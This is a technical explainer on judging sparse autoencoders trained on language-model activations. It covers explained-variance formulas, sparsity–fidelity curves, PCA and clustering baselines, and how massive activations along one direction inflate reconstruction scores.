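# Judging sparse autoencoders by explained variance, dead and dense latents, and decoder geometry

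## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it would mean for one to be good

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It approximates each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. If training has gone well, each direction stands for one thing that the language model represents, such as Arabic script or female names. Researchers can't check this against a list of what the model represents, because no such list exists. They instead use measures that are easy to compute: how closely the sum matches the original state, how many of the learned directions are never used, and the angles between directions.

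### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE studies use, the activation passed from layer to layer has 2,304 numbers.

Researchers call the coordinates of such a vector neurons when the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. This is called polysemanticity, and it makes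 the vector hard to interpret one coordinate at a time, because you can't infer much about what the network has detected from knowing that a neuron is active.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this view, a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron, and the network stores more features than it has dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere. When one is active, every feature whose direction is slightly aligned with it looks slightly active too. This interference does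 little harm if each feature is active on few inputs, because two features that would interfere then rarely occur together, and the network's nonlinear functions can filter out small amounts of noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment, lists sparsity and a tolerance for some interference as the two conditions for superposition, and infers that frequent features may need directions with less interference than rare ones.

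Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to plot. They trained a model to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from toy models to real networks.

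Written as a formula, superposition claims that an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ coordinates is

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the feature directions and almost all of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero for any one token.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the formula holds, the goal is to recover the $\mathbf{f}_j$ from a large sample of activations. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and there are stronger algorithms for it than an SAE. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it scales to billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot read out.

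An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the activation into a longer vector $\mathbf{z}$ that is mostly zeros, and the decoder turns $\mathbf{z}$ back into an approximation of the activation:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i} z_i \mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each entry $z_i$ is a latent, and it fires when it takes a non-zero value. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, which it adds to the output when it fires. The decoder directions form the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width. Many papers also call latents "features", which is unfortunate because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is what we want to find out.

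Training adjusts both steps to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z}).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The two pull against each other, since with a fixed width a sparser code generally means a worse reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$ vary from one kind of SAE to the next:

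- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the version in *Towards Monosemanticity*, sets negative encoder outputs to zero and charges for the sum of the latents' values, $S(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_i z_i$.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it on GPT-4.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same rule to a whole batch of tokens at once, so one token can use more than $k$ latents and another fewer.
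- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises the count of active latents.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add a demand to a rule such as BatchTopK: the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on up to the full width.

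Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the output or which latents are active. To prevent this, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty normally keep each decoder direction at length one.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is non-zero. These frequencies add up to L0, so the average frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents (the SAE's width). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of width 73,728 on Gemma-2-2B, and at an L0 of 160 the average latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens. Individual latents can differ greatly from this average, since some never fire (dead latents) and others fire on a large share of tokens.

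### One vector, worked by hand

Take an activation with two coordinates, $\mathbf{x} = (3.2,\ 3.9)$, and an SAE of width three with decoder directions

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0), \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1), \quad \mathbf{d}_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Suppose the encoder directions are the same three vectors and all biases are zero. The encoder outputs are then the dot products of $\mathbf{x}$ with each direction, which are 3.2, 3.9 and 5.04.

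A plain ReLU keeps all three latents because they are positive, and the reconstruction is $(6.22,\ 7.93)$, about twice as large as it should be. An encoder bias of −4 on every latent sets the first two to zero, but it also reduces the third from 5.04 to 1.04, which shrinks the reconstruction to $(0.62,\ 0.83)$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this problem to explain why ReLU is a poor fit, since the bias that removes false activations also makes the genuine one too small. TopK with $k = 1$ and JumpReLU with a threshold of 4 both avoid the problem. They keep only the third latent, at its full value, so $\mathbf{z} = (0,\ 0,\ 5.04)$ and the reconstruction is $(3.02,\ 4.03)$. The squared error is 0.048, compared with a squared length of 25.45 for $\mathbf{x}$.

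The same numbers show how to compare directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ have a cosine of 0, while $\mathbf{d}_3$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second.

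If we delete the third latent and let the other two fire together, the smaller SAE reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly, as $3.2\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 3.9\,\mathbf{d}_2$, at an L0 of 2. If $\mathbf{d}_1$ means "red" and $\mathbf{d}_2$ means "triangle", then $\mathbf{d}_3$ means something like "red triangle". A penalty on active latents favours the SAE that has $\mathbf{d}_3$, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues call this feature composition. The vector $\mathbf{x}$ alone doesn't determine which of the two codes the network uses.

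### Three senses of "good"

People who call an SAE good may mean that its reconstructions are accurate, that its latents are interpretable (a person can say what makes each one fire), or that its latents match the features the network itself uses. Researchers originally hoped that one training objective would deliver all three, but it is easy to construct cases where it does not.

Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a TopK SAE is infinitely wide, $k = 1$, and the decoder directions densely cover the whole space. Every activation then has its own latent, and reconstruction is perfect at the lowest possible L0, but the dictionary contains no structure. Interpretable latents can also fail to match the network's features. A wide SAE may replace a latent for punctuation marks with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each is easy to interpret, but if the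 network uses the general category, the dictionary no longer has a latent for it. In a related failure called absorption, a latent for female names fires on every such name except "Lily", because a dedicated "Lily" latent fires instead. Conversely, a latent could match a real feature but look like noise to a human reader. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network might represent something humans do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold.

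On a real model, researchers can directly measure only the accuracy of the reconstruction. They have both $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so they can compute the error between them, usually as explained variance (one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations). Interpretability has to be judged by a rater. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed five human raters summaries of latents from 81 SAEs and asked them to answer yes, maybe or no to whether each latent had mostly one meaning. They collected 405 ratings, five per SAE, and each SAE had a dictionary of 131,072 latents. A study of this kind can be used to compare families of SAEs, but it provides very little evidence about any single dictionary.

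Checking whether an SAE matches the network's features is harder still, because no one knows the $\mathbf{f}_j$. Even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted it was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether networks are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Researchers can check a dictionary against the truth only on synthetic data, where they pick the directions and mix them into artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues did so with 3,200 known directions of widely varying frequency. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variance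 but recovered only 7–9% of the directions.

### Three stand-in tests

Researchers have built indirect tests of the second and third senses for real models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) collects several of them in one public benchmark, and three of these recur throughout the literature.

In auto-interpretability scoring, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of the latent. A language model then uses only that description to predict which passages in a new set make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

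Sparse probing takes texts with known labels, such as the language of a document or the profession of the person it describes, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from only a few latents, sometimes just one. High accuracy suggests that the SAE has concentrated the concept in those latents.

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), a test of causal editing, copies selected latent values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris, and feeds the altered activation back into the language model. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes, so that the model places Paris in Japan, and how often other facts stay the same, so that the model still says people in Paris speak French.

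Probing, auto-interpretability and RAVEL all depend on someone's choice of what to ask. Gao and colleagues found that an early auto-interpretability score gave high marks to descriptions that were too broad. For example, one latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still scored well. They also wrote that their own probing test, which used 61 labelled datasets, relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The tests themselves are also difficult to check. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) compared probing scores with the truth on synthetic activations, but could not do the same for auto-interpretability, which needs natural text, or for RAVEL, which needs a real language model to intervene on.

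### How the standard report took shape, 2023–2024

Bricken and colleagues, writing in October 2023, had looked for a single number for evaluating SAEs, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning. Their first candidate measured the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. It failed because runs with an L0 in the hundreds could beat much sparser runs on this measure, and the score did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They said they had found nothing satisfactory and settled for a mix of manual inspection, reconstruction error, toy models with known answers, and feature density (how many latents still fired and how often).

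By mid-2024, it had become standard to report several measures together. Gao and colleagues reported L0, reconstruction error relative to always predicting the mean, and the share of dead latents. They added other tests because, they wrote, a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was not the end goal. In July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported average L0, the fraction of variance unexplained, the rise in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, the shares of latents that fire almost never or on more than 10% of tokens, and both human and automated ratings. They wrote that the principled evaluation of SAEs was "still in its infancy".

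The ratings were the expensive part of evaluation, and some researchers left them out. When Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced BatchTopK in December 2024, they evaluated it on "the standard metrics of reconstruction loss and sparsity". They did not test interpretability, but expected BatchTopK to be as interpretable as TopK because the designs were so similar. In the same month, Karvonen and colleagues complained that most work on improving SAEs checked only whether reconstruction had improved at a given sparsity. Their March 2025 update supported this criticism. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and other designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on the benchmark's other tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse, but they came first on four of the eight measures at the sparsity levels people normally use.

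## Calculating explained variance so that two numbers can be compared

When researchers claim that one SAE reconstructs better than another, they usually compare explained variance, and two people can get very different values of it from the same SAE. The standard calculation starts from $N$ tokens with activations $\mathbf{x}_n$, reconstructions $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n$ and mean activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Dividing the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

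$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert \mathbf{x}_n - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert \mathbf{x}_n - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. An SAE that outputs the mean for every token scores 0%, and one that does worse scores below 0%.

Dividing by the variance matters because raw squared error has no fixed scale. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one model's deeper layers had longer activation vectors and much higher SAE loss than its shallow ones. Code also varies in whether it sums or averages the squared error over a vector's coordinates, which changes the result by a factor of 768 for GPT-2 small. Both differences in scale cancel in the ratio.

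### Two formulas with the same name

A common alternative divides first and averages afterwards:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per-token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_n - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_n \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_n - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose three tokens from a larger sample have squared distances of 100, 1 and 1 from the sample mean, and squared errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The pooled formula gives an FVU of 2/102, so the SAE explains 98.0% of the variance. The per-token formula averages 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 to give an FVU of 0.337, so the SAE explains 66.3%.

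To see when the formulas agree, write $D_n$ for a token's squared distance from the mean and $r_n$ for its error ratio. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \text{FVU}_{\text{per-token}} + \frac{\text{Cov}(r_n, D_n)}{\bar{D}},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average of the $D_n$. They agree if relative error is uncorrelated with squared distance from the mean. In the example the distant token has by far the smallest relative error, so the pooled score is much higher. The per-token formula also breaks down near the mean. Add a fourth token with a squared distance of 0.01 and an error of 0.5, and its ratio is 50. The per-token score falls to about −1,175%, while the pooled score barely moves, to 97.5%.

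Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research who posts as StefanHex, pointed out the discrepancy in a forum note. When he compared scores he had computed with the pooled formula to scores from SAEBench, he got what he called nonsense results. SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for SAEs, both used the per-token formula. He considers the pooled formula the sensible one and could not think of a natural quantity that the per-token formula measures. For SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512-number activations, he found that the two versions of FVU were roughly proportional, but with a different ratio in each layer. Either formula should therefore work for comparing SAEs on one layer, as long as everyone uses the same one.

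This matters beyond one tool because SAEBench is, according to Chanin, the de facto standard suite. Heimersheim contacted its maintainers about changing the formula or offering both, and expected to raise the same change with SAELens. Anyone publishing a score therefore needs to include the software version. Even two current users of SAEBench may be running different code, because its package page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also offers a frozen branch that reproduces the original paper's results.

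People can misread which formula the code uses. In the SAELens version under discussion, the sums ran over the coordinates of one vector, and the average over tokens came after the division, which at least one reader missed. A safer check is to run the function on six one-number activations, 10, −10, 1, −1, 1 and −1, with reconstructions 9, −9, 0.293, −0.293, 0.293 and −0.293. The activations have a mean of zero and the same error ratios as the three tokens above, so the function returns about 98.0% if it pools and 66.3% if it averages ratios.

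Heimersheim mentions a third version, which computes a separate FVU for each coordinate and averages them. If one coordinate has variance 100 and error 1, and another has variance 1 and error 0.5, the pooled explained variance is 98.5% and the coordinate average is 74.5%. This version also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the activation space can change it.

### Centring and scaling

Some code divides by the mean squared length of the activations without first subtracting $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. This raises the score because the mean squared length equals the variance plus $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2$. Heimersheim made this mistake in an early version of an experiment on Pythia-70M, and his logs include the scores before and after the correction. The correction lowered one score from 88.9% to 85.7% at layer 3 and the corresponding score from 80.4% to 72.0% at layer 4. The reconstruction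 errors were the same in both calculations, so $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2$ must be about 22% of the mean squared length at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4. Without centring, an SAE that always outputs the mean would get those percentages instead of zero.

"Subtracting the mean" can also mean subtracting from each activation the average of its own coordinates. Gao and colleagues do this, then scale the result to length one, before computing any errors. They then divide by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so their score is still centred in the usual sense, but it describes the rescaled vectors. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also scale every token's activation to length one before training.

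Multiplying all activations by one constant does not affect explained variance, but scaling each token separately does, because it removes the extra weight that long activations have in the pooled formula. If the three tokens above come from data with mean zero before and after scaling, their squared lengths go from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 1 and 1, and the errors become 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5. The pooled formula then gives 66.3% as well. Per-token scaling is a reasonable choice, particularly if the SAE was trained that way, but scores on activations scaled this way should not be listed in the same column as scores on raw activations.

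### Which tokens count

In many language models, the first token of a passage has an activation with a far larger norm than any other token's. Suppose the token with squared distance 100 is a first token. If we leave it out and keep the mean fixed, both formulas give 50%. Including it and using the pooled formula would give 98.0% for the same SAE.

The length of the passages then matters too. Gao and colleagues use 64 tokens, Heimersheim uses 128, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, evaluate SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 1,024. If the first token's squared distance is 100 times everyone else's, it supplies 61% of the total in a passage of 64 tokens and 9% in one of 1,024. (A single direction can dominate the variance at ordinary positions as well, which is a separate problem.)

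The calculation should exclude padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. Padding adds many copies of nearly the same activation, which also shift the mean. An SAE that has learned to reconstruct padding gets credit for every copy, while one that never saw padding in training may score much lower for no good reason.

The score should come from text that the SAE did not see in training. He et al. trained on 90% of a sample of educational web pages and held out the other 10%, about a billion tokens. I expect overfitting to be small for an SAE trained on billions of tokens, but simpler methods such as clustering often get far less data. If 100,000 tokens fall evenly into 16,384 clusters, each cluster has about six, and their average lies closer to those six than to new tokens of the same kind. The squared error would be roughly 40% higher on new tokens than on the training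 tokens. With a million tokens, the gap is about 3%.

Some papers also report a ratio that resembles explained variance but has a different denominator. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tests whether latents that fired on earlier tokens help to reconstruct later ones. It divides the new pooled error on held-out data by the original SAE's error and subtracts the result from one. A value of 10% means that the error is a tenth lower than the original SAE's, so if the original explained 80% of the variance, the new one explains 82%.

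### Reading a sparsity–fidelity curve

Even with the same formula and tokens, an SAE that uses more latents per token has an advantage, and so does one with more latents to choose from. Gao and colleagues measured both effects for TopK SAEs on GPT-4. With $n$ latents of which $k$ are active, they fitted

$$\text{FVU} \approx e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

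For 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, the formula gives an FVU of about 42%. Widening the SAE to a million latents lowers it to 36%, and raising $k$ to 128 at the original width lowers it to 34%. When two SAEs differ in width or $k$, a new training method can therefore be credited with an improvement only if it lowers FVU by more than these differences. Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across widths is not fair because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck. They also restrict the formula to small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of coordinates in the activation.

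Researchers train each method at several sparsity levels and plot fidelity against L0 to get a sparsity–fidelity curve, holding width, layer, data and training budget fixed. Fidelity can be explained variance or a measure based on the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction. The method with the higher curve at the L0 you plan to use reconstructs better there. The curves also show how many fewer active latents one method needs to reach the same fidelity as another. A single point per method is not enough unless the L0 values match. For example, an SAE with 82% explained variance at an L0 of 60 and another with 80% at an L0 of 40 could lie on the same curve.

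Karvonen and colleagues recommend using several L0 values between 20 and 200, with baselines trained the same way. The range matters because in their own curves, which use the language model's loss, the methods were clearly separated only below an L0 of 100, with BatchTopK first and ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared, although ReLU and one other older design still did worse. They call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating an SAE.

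It isn't always obvious which L0 to plot on the horizontal axis. The SAEs of Luo and colleagues carry latent values forward from earlier tokens. On average only 20 latents fire on a token, the same as in their baselines, but the decoder also receives the carried-over values, so it works with more than 20. Luo and colleagues ran an extra test that limited the decoder to 20 values per token, and found that the reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard SAEs. An evaluator should count all the non-zero values that reach the decoder, including those carried over from earlier tokens.

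A flat explained-variance curve can also be misleading. He et al. trained SAEs at target L0 values of 80 and 160 and found little difference in explained variance at a fixed width, averaged over layers. The language model's loss generally improved with the higher L0, so the extra active latents had a benefit that hardly showed up in explained variance.

### What PCA and clustering would score

A score of 85% sounds high, but its meaning depends on what a method without sparse features would get. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the fixed directions along which the activations vary most. If $v_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction, the first $k$ components explain

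$$\frac{v_1 + \dots + v_k}{v_1 + \dots + v_n}$$

of the total, with $n$ now the number of coordinates, and no other set of $k$ fixed directions does better. PCA must use the same $k$ directions for every token, while an SAE picks a new set each time from thousands. An SAE with an L0 of 50 that explains no more than 50 principal components has gained nothing in reconstruction from that freedom.

K-means clustering is a baseline at the other extreme. It sorts the activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This amounts to an SAE with an L0 of 1, and it doesn't assume that activations are sums of features.

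Heimersheim had thought explained variance was fairly solid evidence for superposition, because an SAE that compresses 512 dimensions into about 100 active latents seemed to capture real structure. But it might only have captured clusters in the data. To test this, he ran K-means on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with the same dictionary sizes as SAEBench's SAEs. He also tried a hybrid that applies PCA before clustering, replacing a few clusters with PCA components to keep the dictionary size the same. The table gives his corrected, centred scores for fits on a million tokens.

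| Principal components before clustering | Layer 3, size 4,096 | Layer 3, size 16,384 | Layer 4, size 4,096 | Layer 4, size 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.7% | 87.4% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 89.8% | 91.2% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| 200 | 96.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 92.5% |

With a single cluster label per token, K-means explains 72–87% of the variance. Moving up one layer lowers explained variance by 12 to 14 points, while making the dictionary four times larger raises it by only 2 or 3, so scores from different layers of the same model are hardly comparable.

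In Heimersheim's first version of this result, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, which SAEs matched only with an L0 above 100, but much of the effect came from mixing the pooled and per-token formulas. After the correction, plain clustering fell well short of the better SAEs, which often explain more than 90%, and the PCA hybrid did about as well as ordinary ReLU SAEs. He concluded that the result is evidence neither for nor against SAEs. He described it as a weekend experiment, not vetted to the standard of a paper, and thought the Pythia-70M SAEs might be weak. The clusters also seemed to have one meaning each, but he checked this only briefly.

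He also reported, tentatively, that clustering explained 70–85% of the variance in random data, and told readers not to trust the figure because he had not checked the code. I think that was the right advice. If the random data were Gaussian noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions, a choice among 16,384 clusters would carry only 14 bits, and information theory caps the explained variance on new data at

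$$1 - 2^{-2 \times 14/512} \approx 3.7\%.$$

Either his random data had most of their variance in a few directions, as real activations often do, or something went wrong in the run. A useful version of this baseline would use Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Such data have no clusters or sparse features, so clustering could score well only by exploiting the uneven spread of the variance.

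### Shrinkage lowers the score of a correct dictionary

Explained variance can also understate how good an SAE is. Suppose an SAE has found the right directions and fires the right latents, but all of its coefficients are 20% too small. On data with mean zero, the reconstruction is $0.8\,\mathbf{x}$ and the squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ times the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$, so the SAE explains 96% of the variance. An SAE with slightly wrong directions and well-sized coefficients could score higher.

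An L1 penalty produces errors of this kind. Take a single active latent with a decoder direction of length one and a true coefficient $a$. Training picks the value $z$ that minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = a - \lambda/2 \quad \text{if } a > \lambda/2.$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount, $\lambda/2$, from every coefficient, so weak coefficients lose the largest fraction of their value. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.5, a coefficient of 5 becomes 4.5, which is 10% too small, and a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.5, which is 50% too small. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK.

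Chaudhry and colleagues keep an L1 penalty but reduce it for latents that are consistently active. They add a squared penalty to stabilise training, which causes some shrinkage of its own. In a test on synthetic data with 1,024 unrelated directions in 256 dimensions, their SAE explained slightly less of the variance than TopK but kept every latent in use, while TopK left some dead. They attribute the lower explained variance to the squared penalty. Ranking the two SAEs by explained variance alone would hide the difference in dead latents.

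Uniform shrinkage can be checked simply by fitting one multiplier and one constant vector that bring the reconstructions as close as possible to the activations, then recomputing explained variance. In the 20% example, the best multiplier is 1.25 and the score rises to 100%. The cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, which Luo and colleagues report alongside explained variance, is 1 in that example even before the fit.

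A single multiplier cannot undo the L1 penalty's uneven effect on strong and weak coefficients. Inference-time optimisation addresses this by holding the decoder fixed and searching for better latent values for each activation. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* reports that it increases the variance SAEs explain. Because the decoder is unchanged, the error this removes came from the encoder's choice of values. The comparison is fair only if the search keeps L0 the same, because otherwise it may improve the score by using more latents.

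## When one direction carries most of the variance

Pooled explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance, so the score mostly measures how well the SAE reconstructs that direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B. These SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

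### Massive activations

The dominant direction comes from a few very large activation values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a coordinate of an activation vector massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. These values appear in a few fixed coordinates and on very few tokens. GPT-2 has them only on the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them on the first full stop or line break, and Mixtral-8x7B on some common words such as "and" and "of".

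The values of massive activations hardly depend on the input text. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B predicted text as well as before when they replaced these activations with their average values, but its predictions collapsed when they set them to zero. The network relies on these activations, which act like constant bias terms and draw attention towards the tokens that carry them. An SAE therefore gets most of its explained-variance score by reproducing a nearly constant value.

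The huge values occur in the middle layers because each transformer block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks add the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds them and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed ratios, so the spikes all lie along one direction. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance on the first principal component (PC1) at every layer of Pythia-160M. It was 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 6% after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies of the model, it never exceeded about 5%.

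Very few tokens are enough to do this. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens sit a distance $A$ away from the rest along one direction, and the activations otherwise have total variance $s^2$, all of it in other directions. The share of variance on the spike direction is then

$$w = \frac{p(1-p)A^2}{p(1-p)A^2 + s^2}.$$

With 1% of tokens displaced by $A = 100s$, $w$ is 99%. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a related bound for activations without the mean subtracted. If the squared length of the first token's activation is $c$ times the sum of all the others', one direction must hold at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. They also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token. The length of that token's activation then stayed within a factor of two of the others',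 and the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction.

### Splitting FVU into PC1 and content

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be a unit vector along PC1 and $\mathbf{e}_n = \mathbf{x}_n - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_n$ the reconstruction error on token $n$. The error has a part along $\mathbf{v}$ and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths add:

$$\lVert \mathbf{e}_n \rVert^2 = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{e}_n)^2 + \lVert \mathbf{e}_n - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{e}_n)\mathbf{v} \rVert^2 .$$

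The centred activation $\mathbf{x}_n - \boldsymbol{\mu}$ splits the same way. Call PC1's share of the variance $w$, the FVU along PC1 alone $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$, and the FVU of everything else the content FVU. Summing over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term vanishes and

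$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w} .$$

If $w = 0.99$ and an SAE explains 99.7% of the variance, its total FVU is 0.003 and its content FVU is about 0.003/0.01, or 30%. An SAE that reproduced only PC1 would explain 99% of the variance. The 30% figure is an upper limit because it assumes no error along PC1. If the same SAE left 0.1% of PC1's variance unexplained, its content FVU would be about 20%. It's therefore better to compute content FVU directly than to infer it from a published score.

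Delisle and Tan did this for TopK SAEs on the middle layers of GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation has coordinates, with $k = 64$. They trained the SAEs on five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens, usually with five random seeds per model. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, and the approximation held to within 0.2% on the nine models for which they report both kinds of FVU. The last two columns give the share of latents that recur when training starts from another seed.

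| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Content unexplained | 50 most important latents that recur | All live latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 66.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 62.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 62.4% |
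| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 49.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 58.1% |
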